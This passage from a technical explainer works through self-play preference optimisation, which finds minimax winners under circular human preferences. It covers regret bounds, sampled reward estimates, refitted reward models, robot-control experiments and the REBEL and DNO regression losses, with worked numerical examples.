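The formula solves the earlier KL-penalised problem with r_t as the reward and the current policy π_t as the reference, where Z_t(x) is again the normaliser. It is also called Hedge, mirror descent or soft policy iteration. Sources that use win probabilities put (1 + r_t)/2 in the exponent in place of r_t. The constant term 1/2 cancels in the normalisation, so the only difference is that the same η gives half the step.

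Take the three-option example, with margins l(a,b) = 0.8, l(b,c) = 0.4 and l(c,a) = 0.2, and start from the uniform policy with η = 1. The first rewards are

- r₁(a) = (0 + 0.8 − 0.2)/3 = 0.2
- r₁(b) = (−0.8 + 0 + 0.4)/3 = −0.133
- r₁(c) = (0.2 − 0.4 + 0)/3 = −0.067

The update multiplies the three probabilities by e^0.2 = 1.221, e^(−0.133) = 0.875 and e^(−0.067) = 0.936, and rescales them. The second round repeats the calculation with the new policy as the opponent:

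| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy π₁ | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Reward r₁ | 0.200 | −0.133 | −0.067 |
| Policy π₂ | 0.403 | 0.289 | 0.309 |
| Reward r₂ | 0.169 | −0.199 | −0.035 |
| Policy π₃ | 0.472 | 0.234 | 0.295 |
| Reward r₃ | 0.128 | −0.259 | 0.001 |

Response a gains probability in both rounds, but its reward shrinks because most of its wins are against b, which is becoming rare. The reward of c rises to just above zero by the third round because the policy produces a, which c beats, more often and b, which beats c, less often.

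So far the policy has moved away from the minimax winner, (0.286, 0.143, 0.571), which gives c most often. SPO's guarantee applies to the average of the policies, and the latest policy alone may behave quite differently. The average of π₁, π₂ and π₃ is about (0.403, 0.285, 0.312). The best opponent against this average is "always a", which has a margin of 0.166, compared with 0.2 against the uniform policy.

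The average matters to the update itself. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and the sum of a response's rewards over t rounds is t times its margin against the average policy so far, which we can write π̄_t. Starting from π₁, the policy after t updates is therefore

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp(η · t · l(y, π̄_t))

Each new policy favours the responses that do well against the whole history of policies. With an infinite step size, it would give only the best response to that history, a rule from 1951 known as fictitious play.

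### One learner instead of two

The usual way to find an equilibrium of a zero-sum game is to have two learners play each other many times. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) showed that the learners' average strategies approach an equilibrium if both learn well enough from experience, and they used this argument to prove the minimax theorem. For language models, this method requires keeping two large networks in memory, and training networks against each other is known to be unstable.

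Swamy and colleagues prove that one learner is enough. Suppose the two learners' policies are p_t and q_t. The first learner's reward for giving y is l(y,q_t). The second has the opposite objective, so its reward for giving y is −l(p_t,y), which equals l(y,p_t) because swapping the responses changes the sign of the margin. If p_t and q_t are the same policy, the two learners receive the same rewards. So if they start from the same policy and use the same update rule, with shared random numbers if the rule involves chance, their policies stay identical in every round. The second learner can then be removed without changing the first's updates.

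The two sign changes are easy to get wrong in code. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) analyses a naive form of self-play in which each output counts twice in the same group, once as the first player with reward r and once as the second with reward −r. The two contributions cancel exactly, so the model learns nothing from the game. SPO credits each response only for its own performance.

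#### Learning without regret

"Learning well enough" has a precise meaning. Imagine a learner that chooses a policy in each round and then sees the reward of every response. The rewards may change from one round to the next in any way at all. The learner's *regret* after T rounds is the extra reward it would have earned by always giving the best single response, chosen in hindsight:

Reg(T) = max_y Σ_t r_t(y) − Σ_t Σ_y π_t(y) · r_t(y)

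An algorithm is *no-regret* if Reg(T)/T goes to zero for all rewards between −1 and 1. Regret that grows in proportion to T is trivial to achieve, as *Lectures on optimization* (2026) points out, but slower growth means the algorithm has learned from earlier rounds.

Always choosing the leader, the response with the highest total reward so far, can perform poorly. Suppose two responses have rewards of 0.5 and 0 in the first round, −1 and 1 in the second, 1 and −1 in the third, and continue alternating. From the second round on, the learner gets −1 every time, while either response alone would have averaged about zero. The exponential update avoids this by moving only part of the way towards the leader. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) presents it as a way of following expert advice, with an average loss that approaches the best expert's.

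#### The proof for the average policy

With the policy-dependent reward, the second sum in the regret is zero, because the policy's average reward against itself is zero in every round. The total reward of a response y over T rounds is T · l(y,π̄), where π̄ is the average of the T policies. Therefore

Reg(T)/T = max_y l(y,π̄)

The right-hand side is the margin of the best opponent against the average policy, and the duality gap is twice that. So the average policy is a 2·Reg(T)/T-approximate minimax winner, meaning its gap is at most 2·Reg(T)/T. Swamy and colleagues prove this in Theorem 2.3 by adding the regrets of the two identical learners. The result holds for every no-regret algorithm, not only the exponential update.

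The "average policy" is a mixture that picks one of the T policies at random to generate each response. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), which proves a similar result for games with more players, notes that using the mixture requires storing the past policies.

### How many rounds the guarantee needs

What remains is to bound the regret of the exponential update. A short argument comes from Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, a method that carries out such updates by regression. Assume first that the regression is exact. One update changes log π(y) by η · r_t(y) − log Z_t. For η at most 1, the inequality e^z ≤ 1 + z + z² gives

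Z_t = Σ_y π_t(y) · exp(η · r_t(y)) ≤ 1 + η · 0 + η²

The middle term vanishes because the average reward is zero, so log Z_t is at most η². Now add up T updates from a uniform start over |Y| responses. A probability can't rise above 1, so log π(y) can grow by at most log|Y| in total, and

Σ_t r_t(y) ≤ log|Y|/η + η · T

If a response kept beating the policy, it would soon have all the probability, so it would be compared only with itself and would stop winning. With the best step size, η = √(log|Y|/T), the regret is at most 2√(T · log|Y|) and the gap of the average policy is at most 4√(log|Y|/T).

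Swamy and colleagues state a looser bound that also covers tasks with several steps:

gap(π̄) ≤ 8H · √(log|A|/T)

Here H is the number of steps and |A| the number of options at each. For a single choice among three responses and a gap of 0.1,

T = (8/0.1)² · log 3 ≈ 7,030 rounds

At that gap, the best opponent wins at most 52.5% of its comparisons. The constant 8 is larger than necessary. Gao and colleagues' constant of 4 lowers the requirement to about 1,760 rounds, and the regret bound √(2T · log|Y|) in *Lectures on optimization* lowers it to about 880. Under all three bounds, halving the error takes four times as many rounds. The step sizes are also small, about 0.025 for the 1,760-round figure, compared with 1 in the worked example.

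The number of responses enters only through its logarithm, but for language models even the logarithm is large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 500 tokens, log|Y| is about 5,760, and with Gao and colleagues' constant the bound is some 9 million rounds. A trained model doesn't start from the uniform policy, though, and against a particular opponent π the same proof works with KL(π ‖ π₁) in place of log|Y|, where π₁ is the starting model. If the opponent gives no response more than 1,000 times as often as the starting model does, this is at most log 1,000, or 6.9, and about 11,000 rounds are enough to hold the opponent's margin to 0.05. The guarantee is then of little use for responses that the starting model would almost never give.

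Umer and colleagues compare language-model methods, two of which fit the model to rewards of this kind round by round, for only three rounds. At T = 3, the bound of Swamy and colleagues for three options is 4.8, which is uninformative because no gap can be larger than 2. This theorem therefore can't explain any success after three rounds. The bound can be very pessimistic, though, since the actual gap of the three-policy average in the worked example was only 0.33.

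Two later results suggest that training could be faster or less cautious. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single learner can get regret of order √T without small steps in the three-option example and other weighted versions of rock-paper-scissors. The learner uses online gradient descent, which penalises squared distance instead of KL divergence, with a sufficiently large constant step and almost any starting point. The theorem doesn't cover the exponential update.

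The other result needs both learners because it relies on *alternating* play, in which one learner updates first and the second responds to the new policy. Nan and Kroer (2026), in *Logarithmic Regret for Alternating Mirror Descent*, prove that with exponential updates, the gap of the averaged strategies then shrinks at a rate of log T/T, much faster than 1/√T. But learners that take turns no longer receive the same rewards, so the argument for deleting one of them fails. SPO may therefore need extra rounds in exchange for using less memory.

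### When one response clearly wins

The slow rate is a worst case, and SPO doesn't pay it when there is an obvious best answer. Suppose that response w beats every other response by a margin of at least Δ, and that no margin among the others is larger than Δ. Compare w with some other response y, one opponent at a time. Against w itself, w ties and y loses by at least Δ. Against anything else, w wins by at least Δ and y by at most Δ. Hence

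r_t(w) − r_t(y) ≥ Δ · π_t(w)

So the probability of w increases relative to that of every other response in every round. If the initial policy is uniform, π_t(w) is always at least 1/|Y|, and after t updates every other response is at most exp(−η·Δ·t/|Y|) times as likely as w.

The three-option example would meet these conditions, with Δ = 0.4, if a beat c 70% of the time instead of losing to it. With η = 1, b and c would then each be at most 0.13% as likely as a after fifty updates. Swamy and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, in which several responses can be nearly tied for best, and conclude that the gap shrinks roughly as |Y|/(Δ·T), ignoring logarithmic factors.

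This addresses the worry that solving a game is a wasteful way to find a response that simple reward maximisation would also find. It is less reassuring for language models, because the bound now grows with the number of responses rather than its logarithm. The condition on the margins is also strict. A response that narrowly beats all the others doesn't satisfy it if those others beat one another by wide margins.

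A similar speed-up is possible even when learners see only one noisy result per round. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a different update rule, Tsallis-INF, achieves regret of order log T whenever a Condorcet winner exists. When none exists, a term of order √T generally remains, but its constant can be small if the equilibrium uses few responses.

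### Estimating the reward from sampled opponents

We can't compute r_t exactly for a language model because it is a sum over all possible responses. But it is an average over the policy's own responses, so we can estimate it by sampling. For a response y, we draw K opponents from π_t, have the annotator compare y with each, score a win for y as 1 and a loss as −1, and take the mean. This estimate is unbiased for any K. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), whose method, SPPO, is easy to confuse with SPO, also starts from the exponential update and estimates win rates from a finite sample in this way.

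With independent judgments, the standard error of the estimate is

√((1 − r_t(y)²)/K)

For K = 5, the standard error is at most 0.45, or 0.22 on the scale of win rates. An estimate from five verdicts can take only six values (−1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1), while the true rewards in the first round of the example were 0.2, −0.133 and −0.067. Response a, the best of the three at that point, would get a negative estimate 32% of the time. Reducing the standard error of its estimate to 0.05 would take about 380 verdicts.

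Some of this noise comes from the annotator. If a preference model gives the probability P(y ≻ y'|x) instead of a single verdict, only the choice of opponents is random. The standard error for a at K = 5 then falls from 0.44 to 0.19, which is still nearly as large as the reward.

Noise of this size is tolerable if it averages out. The exponential update sums rewards over the rounds, so if a response gets a fresh estimate each round, independent errors largely cancel over a thousand rounds. But a language model rarely generates the same long response twice, and a method that trains in large batches may run for only a few rounds. The errors then have to cancel across different responses and prompts, which depends on how well the network generalises.

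Swamy and colleagues show that even with a single comparison per round, the gap of the average policy falls like 1/√T, up to logarithms, if the learner divides each result by the probability of the response that produced it and occasionally tries responses at random. The division gives a rare response a large credit when it appears, which makes its average credit correct. For |Y| possible responses, Ito and colleagues give the standard rate for this kind of feedback as roughly √(|Y|/T), whereas the full-information rate depends on |Y| only logarithmically.

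In practice, SPO's version for prompts samples k responses to each prompt and scores each response by its average margin over the other k − 1. Comparing six responses with one another takes 15 judgments, whereas sampling five separate opponents for each would take 30 judgments and 30 more responses. If swapping two responses only flips the sign of the annotator's margin, the scores in a group add up to exactly zero, just as the true rewards average to zero under the policy.

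The number of pairs still grows with the square of the group size, which *IRPM* (2026) raises as an objection to pairwise judges in reinforcement learning. Umer and colleagues avoid most of this computation with a preference model that processes each response once, turns it into a short list of numbers, and computes all 28 comparisons in a group of eight from those lists. Unlike single scores, the lists can represent circular preferences.

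#### Why the queue doesn't work for prompts

For robot-control tasks, Swamy and colleagues found a method that needs even fewer new samples. A response in these tasks is a *trajectory*, the record of one whole attempt at the task. SPO keeps a queue of recent trajectories, typically 10 to 100, and scores each new one by its average margin over the queue. The new trajectory then replaces the oldest one in the queue. Each update needs only one new trajectory because the queued ones serve as its opponents.

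The queue contains outputs from slightly older policies, so the score only approximates r_t. A longer queue reduces sampling error but makes the opponents more out of date. For tasks with noisier preferences, Swamy and colleagues used a queue of 100 instead of 10 and kept less past experience for training, so that old judgments would be discarded sooner.

The method requires every trajectory to be an attempt at the same task. Replies to different prompts can't be meaningfully compared, since a poem is not better or worse than an answer about tax law. A separate queue for each prompt would work only if prompts recurred before their stored replies became outdated. So for a language model, SPO has to sample at least two responses to every prompt and compare them. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this as a disadvantage relative to a reward model, which can score a single response.

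Human annotators can't answer after every policy update, but the policy can stay fixed while they judge a batch of pairs. The guarantee still holds if the batch size grows more slowly than √T.

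## Refitting a reward model at every round

SPO scores responses by direct comparison. An engineer could instead keep the usual reward model and retrain it every round on comparisons between the current policy's own responses. Swamy and colleagues suggest, without proof, that standard reward-based training, or DPO, may then find minimax winners on average if the reward model is updated often enough. This is exactly true for one way of fitting the reward model and roughly true for the usual way, as long as the policy moves in small steps.

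Engineers already refit reward models, but for a different reason. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model trained on the initial policy's outputs has seen few very good responses, so its scores become unreliable as the policy improves. Some developers therefore collect new comparisons of the updated policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. This is called *iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The policy can change greatly between rounds. Ye and colleagues cite a 2022 training run in which responses became, on average, more than e^25 (about 72 billion) times as probable as under the initial model.

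Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a simulated benchmark to study repeated refitting. Policies exploited the reward model's quirks less and less over the rounds, because the reward models came closer to the benchmark's true preferences. Refitting in that setting improves the estimate of a fixed target, but when preferences are cyclic, the target changes with the policy and refitting has to track those changes.

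### A score fitted by least squares

The simplest case uses squared error in place of the Bradley–Terry log-loss. Fix a prompt, draw y and y' independently from π_t, and choose a score s for every response to minimise

E[(s(y) − s(y') − l(y,y'))²]

If the annotator gives only a verdict of 1 or −1, the best score is the same, because the verdicts average out to the margin.

Swamy and colleagues don't work out this case, but the calculation is short. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each s(y) is zero. For every response that the policy can produce, this means

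Σ_y' π_t(y') · (s(y) − s(y') − l(y,y')) = 0

and therefore

s(y) = r_t(y) + Σ_y' π_t(y') · s(y')

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in the exponential update. A scalar reward model refitted in this way therefore gives exactly SPO's updates, and the same guarantee holds for the average policy, even when preferences are circular.

This may seem odd, since no score can agree with a circle of majorities. The running example, with the uniform policy supplying the pairs, shows how both can be true:

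| Pair | True margin | Difference in fitted scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.467 |
| b against c | 0.4 | −0.067 | 0.467 |
| c against a | 0.2 | −0.267 | 0.467 |

The fitted scores predict the wrong winner in two comparisons. But each response does 0.467 better than predicted against one rival and 0.467 worse against the other, so the errors cancel in its average. Because the update uses only these averages, a reward model can predict individual comparisons poorly and still give exactly the right next small step.

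Statisticians call this kind of fit HodgeRank. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) shows that when all pairs have equal weight, the fitted scores are the Borda count and the errors are purely cyclic. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives the general version, in which each pair has its own weight. On-policy sampling weights each pair by π_t(y) · π_t(y'), so the fitted scores become the policy-dependent reward instead of the Borda count.

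The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a score that can be set separately for each response. A neural network has to score all responses to all prompts with the same parameters, which can cause serious errors. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem about reward models that are linear in a fixed list of features. For a wide family of losses, there are cases where the best-fitting model scores a response below one that every annotator considers worse.

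In exchange, a network can combine information from many comparisons and score a single response without comparing it to others. Engineers still need pairs of responses to fit the model, but they can then score any number of further responses without collecting more judgments.

### A score fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss

Most reward models use the log-loss instead. Its best fit reproduces each response's average win rate against whatever supplied the pairs, as Munos and colleagues proved for a fixed data policy. If the current policy supplies both responses, the condition becomes

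Σ_y' π_t(y') · σ(s(y) − s(y')) = (1 + r_t(y))/2

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the ranking result for uniformly sampled pairs, and Halpern and colleagues state it for pairs drawn from any distribution, so a Bradley–Terry model refitted on-policy always ranks the responses in the same order as r_t. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Zermelo, whose work preceded Bradley and Terry's.

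The scores differ in size from the true rewards, though. When all the comparisons are close, the sigmoid is nearly a straight line with slope 1/4, so the score is about 2r_t plus a constant. In the running example with a uniform policy, a's score is 0.69 above b's and 0.55 above c's, about twice the gaps in the true rewards, 0.33 and 0.27. When a comparison is lopsided, the gap in scores is more than twice the gap in rewards. Against a policy that almost always gives a, the reward of c is 0.2 and its score is 0.41 above a's, which is still about double. The reward of b is −0.8, but its score is 2.20 below a's, which is 2.75 times as much. A response that lost every comparison would have no finite score.

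Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) found a related difference between the two losses in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. They apply both losses to on-policy pairs, but define the score using the policy's own probabilities and keep a KL penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy. With squared error, training can converge only to the equilibrium of the game that includes this penalty. With the log-loss, which gives an online version of DPO, it generally converges to a different policy. When there are only two responses, the two losses lead to the same policy only if the annotators are evenly split. If one response wins two-thirds of the time, the log-loss produces about four times as large a change in log-odds as squared error does. Changing the weight on the KL penalty would remove this difference with two responses, but generally no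 single weight can remove it when there are more responses and unequal margins.

#### Where the updates stop

Suppose the policy π_t gives every response nonzero probability, and an exponential update with the Bradley–Terry score leaves it unchanged. All the scores must then be equal, since any difference would shift probability between responses. Equal scores mean equal win rates against π_t, and so equal rewards. These rewards must all be zero, because π_t's average reward against itself is zero. No response beats π_t, so it is a minimax winner.

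The condition that every response has nonzero probability is necessary. The update also leaves the policy "always a" unchanged, because the other responses have probability zero and multiplying zero by any number gives zero. But "always a" is not a minimax winner in the running example, because c beats a.

Identifying where training can stop doesn't prove that it gets there, and SPO's proof for the average policy no longer applies directly. The exponential update still has low regret when the fitted scores replace the rewards, as long as the scores stay bounded. But the last step of the proof relies on a response's true rewards over T rounds adding up to T times its margin against the average policy. The Bradley–Terry scores have no such simple sum, because how much they exaggerate the margins varies from round to round.

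In an extreme case, the policy in the running example keeps circling and spends nearly all its time close to "always a", "always b" or "always c". The circling can continue only if each response's gains and losses cancel over time. With the true rewards, they cancel when the average policy is the minimax winner, (0.286, 0.143, 0.571). With Bradley–Terry scores, they cancel at about (0.246, 0.118, 0.637), because near each of these three policies the score gaps are the log-odds of the comparisons. Response b beats that average policy 52.9% of the time, so the error is modest. It would shrink quickly with smaller margins, since the score differs from 2r_t only by about the cube of the margins.

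How the labels are prepared can matter more than the loss. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair and discard the size of the majority. A model refitted on such labels estimates how often a response wins the vote against the current policy. When three responses form a cycle, every majority counts the same whatever its size, so the policy's resting point gives each response a probability of one-third. In the running example, a would beat that policy in 60% of comparisons, however often the model was refitted.

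### Comparisons from older policies

Reward models often learn from a *replay buffer*, a store of responses from many earlier rounds. If both responses in a pair come from a buffer with overall distribution μ, the same derivation holds with μ in place of π_t. The least-squares score becomes a response's average margin against the buffer, and the Bradley–Terry score ranks responses by their win rate against it.

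Suppose that the buffer holds 80% a and 10% each of b and c, while the current policy has moved on and gives c 80% of the time and the others 10% each:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin against the buffer | 0.06 | −0.60 | 0.12 |
| Average margin against the current policy | −0.08 | 0.24 | −0.02 |

The buffer makes c look best and b by far the worst, but against the current policy, b is the best response and the only one with a positive reward. A reward model trained on this buffer would keep pushing the policy towards c long after c had stopped being a good choice.

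Old data aren't always harmful, however. SPO's policy after t exact updates depends only on the starting policy and on each response's margin against the average of all past policies. If the buffer contains equal numbers of responses from every round, a least-squares score measures exactly that margin, up to a constant. An engineer could then go back to the starting policy π₁ in each round and solve

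maximise over π: E[s(y)] − (1/(ηt)) · KL(π ‖ π₁)

The solution is the same as SPO's next policy. The KL weight has to fall over the rounds, and the starting point has to be π₁. Applying the full-history score to the latest policy instead, with the same η, would count the early opponents again in every round.

The pairs also have to mix responses from different rounds. If annotators compare only responses from the same round, and each round's policy nearly always gives one answer, almost every pair contains the same answer twice, and the buffer holds hardly any information about how different answers compare.

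### Why the steps must be small

Engineers usually optimise the policy thoroughly against one reward model before fitting the next. With circular preferences, this makes the policy cycle. In the running example, response a has the highest reward under a uniform starting policy, so full optimisation leads to "always a". The best response to "always a" is c, to "always c" is b, and to "always b" is a again.

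A KL penalty of the usual size doesn't prevent this. Suppose that in every round the engineer fits a Bradley–Terry model to unlimited on-policy comparisons, then finds the policy that is exactly optimal for it, with the uniform policy as the reference and β = 0.1:

| Round | Policy that supplies the pairs | Highest score | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one third each | a | a, 99.5% |
| 2 | a, 99.5% | c | c, 98% |
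| 3 | c, 98% | b | b, over 99.9% |
| 4 | b, over 99.9% | a | a, over 99.9% |

The policy cycles even though each reward model in this table is as good as a scalar model can be and is refitted after every policy update. Averaging the policies doesn't help much. The policy spends one round at each response in the cycle, so the average gives each a probability of about one-third, and response a beats this average in 60% of comparisons. A much larger β would damp the cycle, but only by holding the policy close to the reference.

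With small steps, the opponent changes slightly each time, and the rewards change before any response holds most of the probability. The response that is hardest to beat then keeps its probability for longer. The average under SPO therefore favours c, even though each of the three responses is the best reply at some point.

Another fix is to keep the whole history in the buffer. Full optimisation then amounts to fictitious play, whose average policy converges to an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, though possibly very slowly. The choice of loss doesn't matter here, because the Bradley–Terry score and the true margin rank the same response highest.

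### The three-action experiment

Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a refitted reward model. They call this baseline "maximally iterative" because it could query the preference function throughout training. Within each task, both methods used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and policy network. Apart from some tuned settings, the methods differed only in how they assigned rewards.

The smallest test had three actions and no prompt. Each of three groups of annotators cared about only one pair of actions, and their combined preferences formed a cycle. Swamy and colleagues varied the sizes of the groups to create a range of cycles with known minimax winners. They trained for 50 million steps and reported the average choice of action over the whole run.

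SPO came very close to the minimax winner for every group size. The reward model always led to a policy that chooses one action almost every time. At first sight, this refutes the remark that frequent refitting may be enough.

Swamy and colleagues attribute the corners to the reward model forcing a total order on the actions, but that can't be the full explanation. A least-squares model also orders the actions, yet it reproduces SPO's rewards exactly because the order can change at every refit. The corners don't look like the best-response cycle either. A policy that kept moving between corners would have an average somewhere in the middle, so the policies in the experiment must have got stuck.

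The most likely reason is that the reward model ran out of informative comparisons. Once a policy gives a 99.9% of the time, only about one on-policy pair in 500 contains two different actions. Each training batch held 64 comparisons, so such a pair would appear roughly once in eight batches. The other pairs compare a with itself and provide no information. The score of c can stay wrong for a very long time, and training does not push the policy to try c again. Stored responses from earlier rounds would supply more varied pairs, but their scores would reflect older opponents.

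SPO has less of this problem. Whenever the policy tried a rare action, SPO compared it with the 1,000 actions in its queue, so even the first appearance of c could earn an accurate reward. The reward model could only return the score it had last learned. The comparison between the two methods was therefore also uneven in how much feedback went into each reward.

Timing probably contributed, since the baseline updated its reward model with one batch every 16 policy updates, far short of a complete refit after every small step. Swamy and colleagues found that the policy settled too early on an arbitrary action if they refit less often or used a smaller entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping choices varied. They eventually gave the baseline a bonus 100 times as large as SPO's. They also tried refitting more often, because their theory suggested that it could work, but training became unstable.

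One way to supply the missing comparisons is to draw the responses being scored and their opponents from different distributions. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) draws the two responses in each training pair uniformly from all the options and draws a third response, the opponent, from the current policy. It uses this sampling scheme to train the policy's own log-probabilities, but the scheme would also work for a separate reward model. If the reward model fits s(y) − s(y') to the difference between the two responses' margins against the opponent, it recovers r_t even for actions that the policy almost never takes. Uniform sampling would be easy with three actions. For a language model, a uniform draw from all possible texts would be gibberish, so a practical version would need another source of varied, sensible responses.

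One reasonable implementation failed badly in the experiment, but this doesn't rule out refitting in general, because the derivations assume that every response keeps being compared, and that assumption fails at a corner.

### Robot control

#### Running in circles

The other tasks used simulated robots and compared whole attempts. In the one with circular preferences, a four-legged robot called Ant walked on a flat plane, and only its final position counted. The preference rule divided the plane into slices around a centre. An attempt lost to any that ended in the slice just ahead of it, which spanned an eighth of a full turn, and within a slice it was better to end further from the centre. No direction is best, because one slightly further round always beats it. By symmetry, a minimax winner should end in all directions equally often and far from the centre.

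Over the course of training, the SPO robot repeatedly swept out full circles with an average radius of about 10, beyond which extra distance brought no benefit. This pattern appeared in all ten runs. It matches the theory, since the policy favoured a particular direction at any one moment and spread evenly over directions only when averaged over training time.

The evidence is only qualitative, though. Swamy and colleagues couldn't compute the exact minimax winner for this task, and they report no result for the reward model. The preference function printed in their appendix also breaks the rule that swapping two attempts must swap the result. For instance, if both robots end up more than 10 units from the centre, the distance part of the function gives the win to whichever attempt is listed first. SPO's proof relies on that rule, so the task illustrates the circling behaviour better than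 it tests the theorem.

#### When a true reward exists

Reward models should work best when the preferences come from a reward. Swamy and colleagues tested this on standard control tasks, where the attempt with the higher total reward always won the comparison. They ran each method ten times per task. SPO learned at least as fast as the refitted reward model, measured in simulator steps.

SPO also needed fewer judgments than the reward model, about 1 million compared with 2.5 million, so its advantage did not come from asking the annotator more often. These totals correspond to some 10,000 attempts for SPO, with a queue of 100 opponents, and about 39,000 updates for the reward model, with 64 comparisons each. Neither method had been tuned to save judgments, which were free and instant in this experiment, and the counts could be quite different if people had to supply them.

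The results changed when Swamy and colleagues flipped a share of the judgments at random. SPO then did about as well as the reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. Flipping each judgment with probability ε multiplies every average margin by 1 − 2ε. For ε below one half, this weakens the signal relative to the noise but doesn't change the ranking of the attempts or the minimax winner.

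A reward model has an advantage here because it learns from many comparisons at once and averages out their errors, while SPO scores each attempt only from that attempt's own comparisons. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a learned preference model, updated during training, might remove SPO's disadvantage. Human judgments are noisy, so this result supports refitting a reward model when preferences are not strongly circular.

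#### A goal that depends on timing

In another task, the robot had to collect as much reward as possible without exceeding a set limit during the last quarter of the attempt. A robot that earned reward at a steady rate could collect at most four times the limit in total. To do better, it had to earn quickly at first and then slow down. SPO consistently collected more than four times the limit, while the reward model often had difficulty reaching that total.

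Refitting explains less of this result than it might seem to, because the reward model in these experiments scored each step from the robot's current state and action, with no information about earlier steps. This makes it hard to express a rule about one part of the attempt, however often the model is updated. A model that scored whole attempts would not have this limitation, and reward models for language usually score the whole response.

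#### Stopping the updates

Swamy and colleagues also froze the reward model partway through training while the policy continued to learn from it. Performance was consistently worse than with continued refitting. This result is the paper's most direct support for refitting, and it appeared even though the tasks were not built around circular preferences. The frozen model probably became less accurate as the policy moved away from the data used to train the model, which is the same problem that motivates iterated RLHF.

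## Using the policy itself as the regression model

A reward model refit in every round only supplies the scores for the next policy update. REBEL (Gao and colleagues) and Direct Nash Optimization (DNO; Rosset and colleagues) omit this model. They train the policy until its implicit reward, the reward for which it would be the exact update, matches the policy-dependent reward. DPO also fits a reward through the policy, but it uses only which response won, while REBEL and DNO use the size of the difference in reward.

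### Cancelling the normalising constant

Taking the logarithm of the exponential update and dividing by η gives

(1/η) log(π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) = r_t(x,y) − (1/η) log Z_t(x)

The left-hand side is the implicit reward of the new policy. As in DPO, the normaliser Z_t(x) drops out when one subtracts the same equation for a second response y' to the same prompt:

(1/η) [log(π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − log(π_{t+1}(y'|x)/π_t(y'|x))] = r_t(x,y) − r_t(x,y')

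A language model can compute the probability of any finished response, so the left-hand side is easy to evaluate. REBEL minimises the average squared difference between the two sides:

L(π) = E[((1/η) [log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − log(π(y'|x)/π_t(y'|x))] − [r_t(x,y) − r_t(x,y')])²]

Here y comes from the current policy π_t, and y' comes from a base distribution μ, which can be π_t itself or a fixed collection of responses. The basic version of REBEL uses an ordinary reward r(x,y) instead of r_t.

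The exponential update makes this loss zero, its minimum, and is the only policy that does so if any two responses can appear as a pair. In that case, zero loss means that log(π/π_t) − η·r_t has the same value for every response to a prompt, and taking exponentials gives the exponential update.

The first round of the three-option example, with a uniform starting policy and η = 1, confirms this:

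| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward r₁ | 0.200 | −0.133 | −0.067 |
| Implicit reward of π₂ | 0.189 | −0.144 | −0.077 |

Each implicit reward is lower than the true one by log Z₁, about 0.011. The difference between a and b is 0.333 in both rows.

The target also limits how much the policy changes. If a always wins in the data, DPO's loss keeps falling as the policy raises the probability of a relative to b. REBEL's loss for this pair is lowest when the log-ratios differ by 0.333, and training reduces the difference if it grows larger.

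The regression is closely related to the *natural policy gradient*, a reinforcement learning method that Kakade published in 2001. A natural gradient step limits how far a network's output probabilities move, whereas an ordinary gradient step limits how far its parameters move. To do this, it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which has a row and a column for every parameter and is far too large to compute for a language model. Gao and colleagues prove that if one replaces log π in REBEL's loss with its linear approximation around the current parameters, the least-squares solution is a natural policy gradient step. REBEL avoids the matrix by running ordinary gradient descent on the original loss. In the three-option example, with one adjustable number per response, the differences in log-probability are already linear in those numbers, so the natural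 gradient step and the exponential update are the same.

### A third response as the opponent

With general preferences, r_t(x,y) is an average over the policy's own responses, so one has to estimate the regression target. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues draw a third response y'' from π_t and compare both y and y' with it. The target becomes

l(x,y,y'') − l(x,y',y'')

A squared loss is lowest at the average of its targets. The targets average to r_t(x,y) − r_t(x,y') over y'', so the exponential update is still the exact solution even with one random opponent per pair.

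For the pair a and b in the first round, the target is 0.8 if the opponent is a, 0.8 if it is b and −0.6 if it is c. These average 0.333, the difference the policy has to learn, but their standard deviation is 0.66, about twice that. Even the exact update has an average squared loss of 0.44 on this pair, so a training loss that levels off well above zero does not mean the regression has failed.

One round with general preferences then goes as follows:

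1. Keep a copy of the current policy as π_t and sample three responses to each prompt.
2. Ask the annotator to compare y with y'' and y' with y''.
3. Compute the log-probabilities of y and y' under π_t and store them.
4. Train the policy to minimise the squared loss, and start the next round from the result.

If the annotator only picks a winner from each pair, a win should count as 1 and a loss as −1. Gao and colleagues score them as 1 and 0, which halves the reward differences. Their formula for this case also compares y with y' instead of with y'', apparently a misprint.

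The third response matters most when y' is not sampled from the current policy. When y and y' are both independent samples from π_t, one can regress on their own margin l(x,y,y') without estimating win rates, because the least-squares fit to on-policy margins recovers r_t up to a constant.

### The cross-entropy loss of DNO

Rosset and colleagues start from the same equation for pairs but turn both sides into probabilities with the sigmoid. For a pair y₁ and y₂, let

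z = σ(r_t(x,y₁) − r_t(x,y₂))

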